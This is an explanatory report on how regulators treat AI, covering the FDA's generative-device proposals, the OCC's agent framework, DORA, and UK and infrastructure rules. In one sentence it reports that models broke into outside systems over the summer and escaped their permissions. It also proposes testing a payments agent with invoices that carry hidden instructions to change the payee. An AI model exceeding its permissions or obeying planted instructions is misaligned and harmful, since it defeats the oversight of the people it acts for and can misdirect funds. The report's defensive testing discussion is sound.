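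Testing a model without its users can also overstate how well it works in practice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but developers can only find out by testing them with people.

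### Why tests for fixed software fit poorly

A conventional program that looks for pneumonia takes one kind of input and gives one of a few outputs. Testers can run it on several thousand X-rays and measure how many cases it misses and how many healthy patients it flags. If nobody changes the software, the results remain valid for similar patients.

Patients can type anything into a language model, and it may answer the same question differently each time, so testers can only sample the possible conversations. If they run 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a product that holds a million conversations a year could still give up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

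Updates weaken the evidence further. Many generative devices will rely on another company's model, as Covington notes, and that company may update it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers new testing. But a generative product may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without any distinct event to trigger a test. A more basic problem, according to Lenz, is that nobody has explained how to specify what a product with such varied outputs should do, and manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from that specification.

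An agent's errors compound over the steps of a task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A doctor can disregard a bad suggestion, but an agent may have cancelled the appointment or sent the prescription before a doctor sees the mistake.

### The FDA's idea of an exam for generative devices

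On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't settle whether its ideas fit the agency's legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA would rank each AI function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting stroke treatment. Adding "talk to your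 doctor" to a firm instruction does not lower its rank.

Testing would resemble medical licensing, which doesn't require doctors to face every possible case first. The device would first go through a large set of standard tests. It should recognise emergencies without sending patients to hospital unnecessarily, resist attempts to push it outside its role, flag uncertainty, calculate doses correctly and give consistent answers when a patient rewords a question. An agent should also detect when one of its tools has failed, and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the frontier model.

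The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It might run the device on past patients' data, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside staff who can't see its output. It could also have trained actors play patients, have clinicians review real cases, or run a prospective study. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't suggest a prospective trial for every device.

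These ideas address the weaknesses in the research fairly directly, particularly the reliance on exam questions, but they lack the details that would make them enforceable. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each risk level would require, how the levels relate to the existing device classes, or which generative tools are devices. Formal guidance could take years. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite. It acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", whereas the EU AI Act requires them to give information to companies that build on their models.

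The most contentious suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. Its clients would also save money. Lenz thinks the monitoring requirements may need new legal powers, and says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade even where its guidance allows it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well after sale.

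Monitoring is probably the only way to keep up with a model that changes every few months, but it is a poor substitute for testing before use when the first sign of a fault could be a death. Relying more on monitoring and less on prior testing makes most sense for functions whose mistakes are minor and reversible, provided that somebody has the power and staff to withdraw a product quickly.

The FDA is already trying a version of it in a pilot called TEMPO, for devices that help outpatients manage conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the agency may choose not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation while a company collects data from real patients. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. Each company must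 plan how to monitor performance and is expected to apply for authorisation later. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, so companies could collect data from some patients without the usual protections of a clinical study.

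## What do financial regulators expect of firms that use AI agents or face AI-driven attacks?

A bank can usually start using a new AI tool without asking its regulator, whereas the maker of a diagnostic device often needs permission to sell it. Financial supervisors mostly check afterwards whether the firm controls the tool well. Most of what they have published on AI agents is guidance. The EU has the strongest binding rules, which require financial firms to test their computer systems and control their suppliers, but legislators wrote them before agents were common. Supervisors are more direct about AI-driven cyberattacks because their rules already require firms to withstand attacks.

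### The sixteen components of the OCC framework

The most detailed US document on AI agents in banking is the framework that the OCC gave its examiners on 4 November 2026. It mainly covers generative AI and agents in ordinary banking work, such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person edited and approved the text.

The framework's sixteen components fall into six groups, with human oversight and cybersecurity each appearing in two. Below are example questions an examiner might ask about an agent, based on the framework and Morrison Foerster's summary of it.

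| Group | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Who or what can start the agent, and who owns it? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm could a mistake do, and could the bank reverse it? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Does a person approve each action? What could an attacker do with the agent's permissions? |
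| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive is accountable? Would monitoring catch a rare but costly failure? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank suspend the agent and carry on the work without it? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the controls still work? |

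Most of these are standard topics in a bank examination, to which the framework adds concerns specific to AI. Data governance normally covers the data that goes into a system, but here it may also cover data the AI system creates, such as prompts, logs and outputs. The resilience component also covers outside agents that reach the bank through its customer channels.

Human oversight can take two forms. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before the agent takes it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank may choose between them based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether it can be undone and how many actions the agent takes.

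### Why a simple agent can outrank a sophisticated tool

The framework suggests that a bank may classify an AI use more by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

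Suppose the agent pays any supplier invoice under $10,000 that matches an order, and makes 5,000 payments a day. If it gets one payment in a thousand wrong, it sends five wrong payments a day, worth up to $50,000 in total. Instant payments settle within seconds and are hard to recover. The drafting tool runs on a frontier model and writes first drafts of credit memos for analysts. It might make a mistake in one draft out of twenty, fifty times the agent's error rate, but those mistakes do little harm if the analysts catch them.

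| | Payments agent | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | Money leaves the bank | An analyst has to correct a draft |
| Agency handed over | It carries out the payment | It only proposes wording |
| Human oversight | None before payment | An analyst reads every draft |

The bank could lower the agent's risk by requiring staff to approve payments to new payees and unusually large payments. Having staff approve all 5,000 daily payments would also lower the risk, but at a minute each this would take about 83 hours a day, the full working day of ten people, and they might soon approve payments without really looking. The drafting tool could become riskier without any change to its model, for instance if the bank let it email customers directly.

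Ranking agents by their permissions makes sense for banks, because a bank can check what it has allowed an agent to do much more easily than it can judge a model's capabilities. The laws on frontier developers instead use computing thresholds, which don't depend on how a customer uses the model.

The weak point is the assumption that an agent will stay within its permissions, which the models that broke into outside systems over the summer did not do. More capable agents are better at finding ways around their limits, so technical sophistication still affects the risk, especially when a tool's low rating depends on the bank confining it to one task. The cybersecurity component partly addresses this by treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the points where an attacker could get in.

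The framework also includes illustrative risk tiers, which banks don't have to adopt. Banks also don't need to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a bank's board is willing to accept) for AI.

### What the framework suggests about testing

Under the framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how important the AI use is, according to Morrison Foerster. The framework sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, which could include the developer replacing the underlying model. Uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, so that the team that built an agent isn't the only one to check it.

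For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test whether it would notice the agent failing, how quickly it could suspend the agent and contain the damage, and how it would keep the service running and correct mistakes. For the payments agent, a sensible programme would include tests with forged invoices and with invoices containing hidden instructions to change the payee's account number. Staff could also practise switching the agent off halfway through a batch and working out which payments had already been sent.

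The OCC suggests that banks test a system in the setting where they use it, but it can't penalise a bank simply for ignoring the suggestion. The EU AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing by deployers.

### Why the revised model-risk guidance leaves out generative AI

Since 2011, US bank supervisors had relied on joint guidance about the risk of bad decisions based on faulty or misused models. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) (Bulletin 2026-13) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, such as conventional credit-scoring models.

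A further reason may be that the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A bank can compare a credit model's estimated probability of default with what borrowers later did. Validation is harder for a language model, which produces text and may be used for hundreds of tasks, or for an agent, which produces a series of actions. It is also harder when another company owns the model and can change it at any time.

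The guidance also excludes fixed rule-based processes that have no statistical or financial theory behind them. It therefore would not have covered the simple payments agent in the OCC's later example even if the regulators had not excluded agents. This example shows that model-risk guidance suits agents poorly, since much of the danger comes from what a system can do rather than from errors in its estimates.

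Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

Bankers have criticised the gap. The American Banker opinion article on the unanswered questions argues that regulators left banks to work out many of the problems with agents. It cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology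 is changing too fast for any fixed framework to keep up.

That defence is persuasive for detailed validation methods, which could be out of date within a year, but less so for basic controls such as keeping an inventory of agents, limiting their permissions and being able to switch them off. The OCC described these controls in general terms less than seven months later.

The November framework partly fills the gap, but only for banks the OCC supervises. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A state-chartered bank could therefore face different questions about an AI agent than a national bank would.

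### What "could" and "may" mean for a bank under examination

Nearly every suggestion in the OCC framework uses "could" or "may", including its main principle, that a bank's controls "could" become more intensive as the possible consequences of an agent's failure increase. Examiners therefore can't treat the sixteen components as a checklist and fault a bank for missing one. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

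The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and soundly and obey the law, whatever technology they use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that failing to comply with the April guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but KPMG's summary, *Model Risk Management*, explains that criticism can follow if "insufficient" risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law.

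If a bank has kept no record of what its payments agent is allowed to do, an examiner can't criticise it just because the framework suggests keeping one. But the examiner can ask how the bank would detect and stop wrong payments, and if staff can't answer, the weak controls may amount to an unsafe practice. A bank that manages the risk well in some other way should satisfy the examiner.

Legal requirements are firmer for lending. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. If a bank lets a language model make the decision and can't establish why it refused someone, the bank may break that law even if its AI governance is good. Banks therefore have very little freedom when they use AI this way, although the framework says "may".

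The OCC has also revised its policy on "matters requiring attention", the written notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem. Compliance Alliance reports that the agency has published the policy for the first time. The revisions are meant to focus examiners on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance, so a missing document alone is less likely to lead to a notice.

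The flexible wording lets examiners adapt to new kinds of agent without waiting for new rules, and small banks don't have to follow a checklist designed for large ones. But even cautious banks can't tell when they have done enough, and careless ones may not discover that their safeguards are inadequate until money has gone missing.

### Credit scoring and insurance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk: credit scoring of individuals and pricing their life and health insurance. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category. The list does not include lending to companies or pricing car insurance.

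The payments agent isn't on the AI Act's list either, although it could rank near the top under the OCC's approach. The Act's financial list mainly covers the risk that people unfairly lose access to credit or insurance, while the OCC's approach covers anything that could seriously harm the bank or its customers. An EU bank that ranked its AI projects only by the Act's categories could overlook its riskiest agents.

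A system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A tool that sorts a loan applicant's documents into folders might qualify, but an agent that analyses the applicant's spending to help a loan officer decide probably would not.

The Act relies heavily on existing bank governance. A bank that builds its own scoring system counts as a provider as well as a deployer. It can meet most of the Act's quality-management duties by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and it can keep the required technical documents and logs with its other regulatory records. It still needs the risk management system, post-launch monitoring and arrangements for reporting serious incidents that the Act requires. The European Banking Authority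 compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions.

The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, but EU data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction simply by having an employee confirm whatever the score suggests.

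### Testing and suppliers under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers, payment companies and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI because it covers firms' computer systems generally. Unlike the AI Act's list of financial uses, it would cover the payments agent.

DORA requires all but the smallest firms to have a testing programme. Every year they must test the systems that support critical or important functions, using methods such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. The testers can be employees, but they must be independent.

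Supervisors also select larger or more important firms, which must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least once every three years. Testers first study which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they work. A "red team" then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, without most staff knowing. The firm must then produce a plan to fix the weaknesses. Large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must use external testers.

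This is a much more realistic test than a questionnaire. A red team could use frontier AI or attack the bank's own agents, but DORA requires neither. Three years is a long interval when developers replace frontier models every few months, so a bank could pass a test in 2026 and face far more capable attackers well before the next one. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, and the annual programme provides some testing in between.

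These tests don't necessarily show whether an agent makes good decisions. An agent could resist every attack and still pay the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice. A bank would have to test the quality of an agent's decisions itself, much as a hospital has to check a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

DORA's supplier rules apply to companies that provide digital services on a continuing basis, which should include access to an AI model over the internet. A bank must:

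- keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors
- check before signing a contract for a critical function whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier
- include certain terms in the contract, including rights to inspect the supplier of a critical function
- plan how to leave the supplier of a critical function without disrupting the service

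The bank remains fully responsible to its regulator regardless of the contract's terms. These duties may be hard to apply to a frontier developer, which could have thousands of business customers and little reason to let each one inspect its premises. DORA allows banks to share audits or use certificates from outside bodies, but they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely when a supplier supports a critical function.

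DORA also lets EU authorities oversee suppliers directly if the financial system depends on them. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated the first nineteen critical suppliers in November 2025. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations. A supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to stop using the service.

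Many banks use frontier models through a large cloud company, so DORA's overseers can examine part of the supply chain even when the model developer isn't on the list of critical providers. They can examine how the cloud company delivers the model but would have a weaker basis for questioning the developer about how it trained the model.

### How the UK and US authorities treat AI-driven attacks

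Supervisors have been more direct about attacks than about banks' own use of AI. In the United States, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a May risk report in which the OCC found that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks. According to the report, AI helps criminals commit fraud, lets less skilled people carry out attacks, and makes attacks faster and more sophisticated. The OCC also noted that banks can use AI to defend themselves.

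The UK authorities went further on 15 May 2026. In a joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at much higher speed and lower cost. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.) They want firms to act in five areas:

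1. Boards should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy, and spending should take account of old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.
2. Firms should be able to find, rank and fix more weaknesses more quickly, using automation where appropriate.
3. They should know which outside software and services they have connected to their networks, including open-source software, and be ready to fix weaknesses that others discover in them.
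4. They should limit access to their systems and data, and consider AI-enabled defences that can work at the speed of an AI-driven attack.
5. They should be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly.

Leaving a known weakness open for weeks becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster, but a hurried fix can stop a bank's systems from working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. The UK authorities therefore ask firms to manage the operational risks of fixing weaknesses faster.

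According to a note at the end, the statement isn't intended to introduce new expectations. Its recommendations are therefore reminders, but binding rules lie behind them. Under the UK's operational resilience rules, larger financial firms must identify their important services and set a limit on how much disruption each could suffer without causing intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. After the joint statement, a firm would struggle to persuade its supervisor that a fast AI-driven attack was implausible.

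### The UK's decision against AI-specific rules

The FCA has said it doesn't plan to write extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, particularly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work for good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. It also runs AI Live Testing, a voluntary programme in which firms test AI in real markets with the regulator's support.

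Existing rules have the advantage of covering new technology immediately. If an AI agent recommends an unsuitable loan, the Consumer Duty applies just as it would if an employee did. But the duty doesn't specify how much testing is enough, or how a senior manager can show reasonable care over a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach in its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, arguing that the authorities' "wait-and-see" attitude exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, and on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

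A bank stress test normally measures whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a deep recession. An AI version could simulate a major developer withdrawing its model for three weeks, or agents at many firms selling the same assets at once. In the joint statement four months later, the authorities promised to monitor frontier AI and work with the industry through an existing resilience group, but they didn't include an AI stress test.

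The committee had the stronger argument on shared failures, because a bank that tests only its own plans can't find out what happens when all its competitors switch to the same replacement supplier at the same time. Existing cyber exercises could cover some of this if the authorities added suitable scenarios.

### The UK's critical third parties regime

UK regulators can also supervise important suppliers directly. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. Regulators' rules for these companies took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated company must map the resources behind its services to financial firms, test whether it could keep those services running in severe scenarios, and report major incidents.

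These duties are binding, and regulators would learn much more about a model supplier through them than they could through a bank's contract. But the duties apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it. When the Treasury Committee reported, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any companies. The committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

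The EU was faster to designate companies, but the UK's duties on designated companies are arguably stronger because the EU's overseers under DORA mainly issue recommendations. Both regimes aim to keep services running, and neither gives a financial regulator a general power to approve a frontier model or judge how well it assesses borrowers.

### Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Canada

Elsewhere, supervisors have mostly chosen guidelines. They differ in how clearly they cover agents and in how much pressure the regulator can apply.

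The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to January 2026. The proposals apply to all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and agents. A firm would list its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Important uses would need stronger controls for areas such as data, fairness, human oversight, testing and suppliers. The authority proposed giving firms twelve months to adjust after it issued the final guidelines.

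Singapore's rating system is close to the OCC's, but it counts technical complexity, which the OCC plays down. Counting complexity may raise the rating of a sophisticated drafting tool whose consequences are modest, but it also accounts for staff finding a complex system's mistakes harder to spot. Breaking such a guideline isn't an offence in Singapore, though it can affect the authority's assessment of the firm.

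South Korea's Financial Services Commission has guidelines for 2026 with seven principles, including governance, reliability, security and financial stability. One principle treats AI as an aid to staff, who remain responsible for the result, so it suits a drafting tool much better than an agent that pays invoices without human approval. The guidelines aren't binding, unlike the AI Basic Act, which can also apply to loan assessments. Korean financial firms have long had to keep internal systems separate from the internet. Since 2024 the commission has let some firms use outside generative models through exemptions from this rule, with security conditions attached, which gives it more control than a guideline would.

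The UAE central bank's guidance note on consumer protection and responsible AI use covers governance, fairness, transparency and human oversight at the firms the bank licenses. A bank that disregards the note risks its licence, so the note may work more like a rule in practice than the OCC framework does.

Canada has taken the opposite approach to US regulators on model risk. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI in its definition of a model. OSFI will expect federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of models, rate their risk and manage each one from design to retirement. The guideline sets supervisory expectations rather than binding rules.

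Canada's approach has the advantage of applying model-risk guidance to generative AI, but checking a model doesn't fully check an agent. A model that is safe for drafting memos could be dangerous when it can make payments, so a Canadian bank would also need to assess the agent's permissions and tools.

| Place | Main document | Treatment of generative AI and agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Bulletin 2026-13 | Excluded | Guidance |
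| US | OCC framework | Main subject | Guidance for examiners, with no expectations of banks |
| EU | DORA | Covered as part of a firm's computer systems | Binding since January 2025 |
| UK | Joint statement | Concerned with attacks that use frontier AI | Reminder of existing rules and expectations |
| Singapore | AI risk management guidelines | Expressly included | Published for consultation in November 2025; not binding in form |
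| South Korea | Financial-sector AI guidelines | AI is an aid to responsible staff | Guidance |
| UAE | Central bank's guidance note | Covered as AI generally | Guidance, with pressure through licensing |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 | AI counts as a model | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 |

### When many banks depend on the same models

A bank can manage its own agents well and still be exposed to a failure that hits many firms at once. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, warned in a non-binding report that dependence on a few AI suppliers could threaten financial stability. It added that firms using similar models might all buy or sell at once, making market swings worse. Its follow-up report in October 2025, also non-binding, found that most authorities were at an early stage of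 monitoring these risks.

A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024 had already found some evidence of concentration. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that UK firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named. These figures predate most banks' use of agents, so they are a poor guide to today's market shares, but they show why cloud companies received attention first.

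The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own financial rules. Its paper *Frontier and agentic AI*, written with a Cambridge research initiative, explains why using several suppliers may not spread a firm's risk. A bank may buy its fraud detector, customer chatbot and coding assistant from three companies that all use the same model or cloud service. A failure in that model or service could stop all three products.

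The paper divides resilience into four parts. "Speed" is whether a firm can fix a weakness before someone exploits it, and "reach" is whether it understands what its direct suppliers depend on. "Authority" is whether it controls the outcomes of its agents' actions as well as which actions they may take. For example, an agent might make ten payments that are each within its limit but together empty an account. "Trust" is whether the firm can restore a service and be confident that the data, identities and transaction records are correct.

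The DFSA also warns that sensible defences can make a wider crisis worse. If a model supplier is hacked, each bank has good reason to disconnect from it, but if many banks suddenly lose their fraud checks as a result, payments could be disrupted well beyond the original attack. No single firm or national regulator can fully assess this risk. The DFSA's paper isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't signal any new requirements.

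A model can also become unavailable for legal reasons, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. A contract with a second supplier helps only if the bank has already tested the replacement model and that model doesn't rely on the same cloud service. A bank that runs a model on its own servers avoids a sudden withdrawal but has to secure and maintain the model itself.

Supervisors need information from many firms to see these shared dependencies. Among the rules compared here, DORA's registers are the best tool for this, because supervisors can combine them to find suppliers that appear repeatedly, including important subcontractors. US regulators have some power to examine companies that perform services for banks, but it is less clear how far that power extends to developers of general-purpose models. The OCC framework mentions concentrations as something a bank may report internally, but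 it does not require the bank to add up its AI risk across all its tools. A bank with hundreds of low-risk tools built on one model could therefore rate each tool correctly and never calculate what it would lose if they all stopped working at once.

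## What must operators of energy, water, transport and telecoms do?

Operators of power grids, water networks, transport systems and phone networks have two duties that people often confuse. If they use AI to help run equipment, they must make sure it doesn't cause an accident. They must also defend the equipment against attackers, who now have AI too. An operator can meet one duty and fail the other, for example by using a pump controller that makes good decisions but is easy to hack.

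Most of the binding rules for operators concern defence against attackers. The EU's main rules on the safety of the AI itself don't start until December 2027, while in the US and UK AI safety is covered mainly by guidance and older safety law.

### Why some mistakes can't be undone

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. In a typical system, sensors measure something like pressure, a small industrial computer compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment, and staff in a control room supervise. Many of these systems stay in service for decades, and their owners often can't update the software without stopping the process it controls.

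Office staff can usually correct a bad output or restore a file from backup, but a wrong command can break a machine. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid.

Water networks have a similar weakness. When a pump or valve suddenly stops the flow, the pressure rises by roughly the density of water, times the speed of the pressure wave, times the change in flow speed. For water moving at 1.5 metres per second in an iron pipe, where the wave travels at about 1,000 metres per second, the rise is 1.5 million pascals, or 15 bar. This rise is several times the normal pressure in a water main and can burst the pipe. Too little pressure is also dangerous, because dirty groundwater can enter through leaks.

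Either problem could result from an AI agent's mistake or a deliberate attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes research showing that such attacks are becoming easier for AI.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU?

The EU AI Act covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public telecoms networks. The Act mostly leaves railways, aircraft and ships to their own safety laws.

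According to the Act's recitals, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category "a narrow gateway". The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines from May 2026.

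| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing fault tickets |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic without changing any signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
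| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of possible outages |

The electricity examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but another example excludes anomaly detection when an operator checks the results. Yet the guidelines also state that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a human check alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, while accepting that a bad forecast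 can affect grid stability.

The draft is firmer about agents. The Commission would treat linked AI components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. So a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into a forecasting tool and a scheduling tool and arguing that each is harmless.

The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Companies may have to redo some of their classifications anyway, because the July amendment changed the definition of a safety component. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note from the law firm Abreu Advogados, advises companies to check whether systems they had already classified still qualify.

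Infrastructure operators have somewhat lighter duties than banks that use AI for credit scoring. They don't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and providers register these systems nationally rather than in the EU's main database.

AI used solely for cybersecurity, such as software that looks for intruders on a grid's network, is not a safety component either. The EU regulates the defence of infrastructure through other laws.

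### Three EU laws on security and resilience

The NIS2 Directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water and waste water, as well as public telecoms network providers of any size. Because it is a directive, it binds operators through national laws. Member states had to pass these by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

Under NIS2, an operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks. These include controlling access, handling software flaws, securing the supply chain, planning for disruption and checking whether the measures work. The board must approve and oversee the measures and take training. Operators must also take account of the state of the art, so if AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw within hours, a monthly update cycle that was adequate in 2023 may no longer be enough. The directive doesn't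 require a particular test of AI.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers non-cyber threats such as floods, sabotage and accidents. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An entity must assess its risks within nine months of receiving notice and have resilience measures in place a month later. A water company that depends on an AI agent should probably include the loss of that agent in its assessment. The directive's main duties don't apply to banks or digital infrastructure, which have their own rules.

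The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of hardware and software. From 11 December 2027, makers of products such as connected pump controllers must put them on the market without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. This should help operators, who can rarely fix a supplier's code themselves. But an AI model that an operator uses only as an online service will often fall outside the Act, unless a product's maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it to work.

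### What Order 14409 has delivered to utilities

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, on cyber defence, gives federal agencies tasks that could directly help a hospital or utility. Most were due within 30 days, by 2 July 2026.

**Directives.** The order directed CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to issue binding directives and other guidance. CISA (2026) released Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly but lets them delay fixing less urgent ones. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026), a notice to water utilities, reports CISA's warning that AI may further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and an attack that uses it.

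CISA's directive binds only federal agencies. CISA strongly encourages everyone else to follow it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Prioritizing updates by risk suits utilities fairly well, because a company that has to stop a pump to update it can't treat every flaw as urgent.

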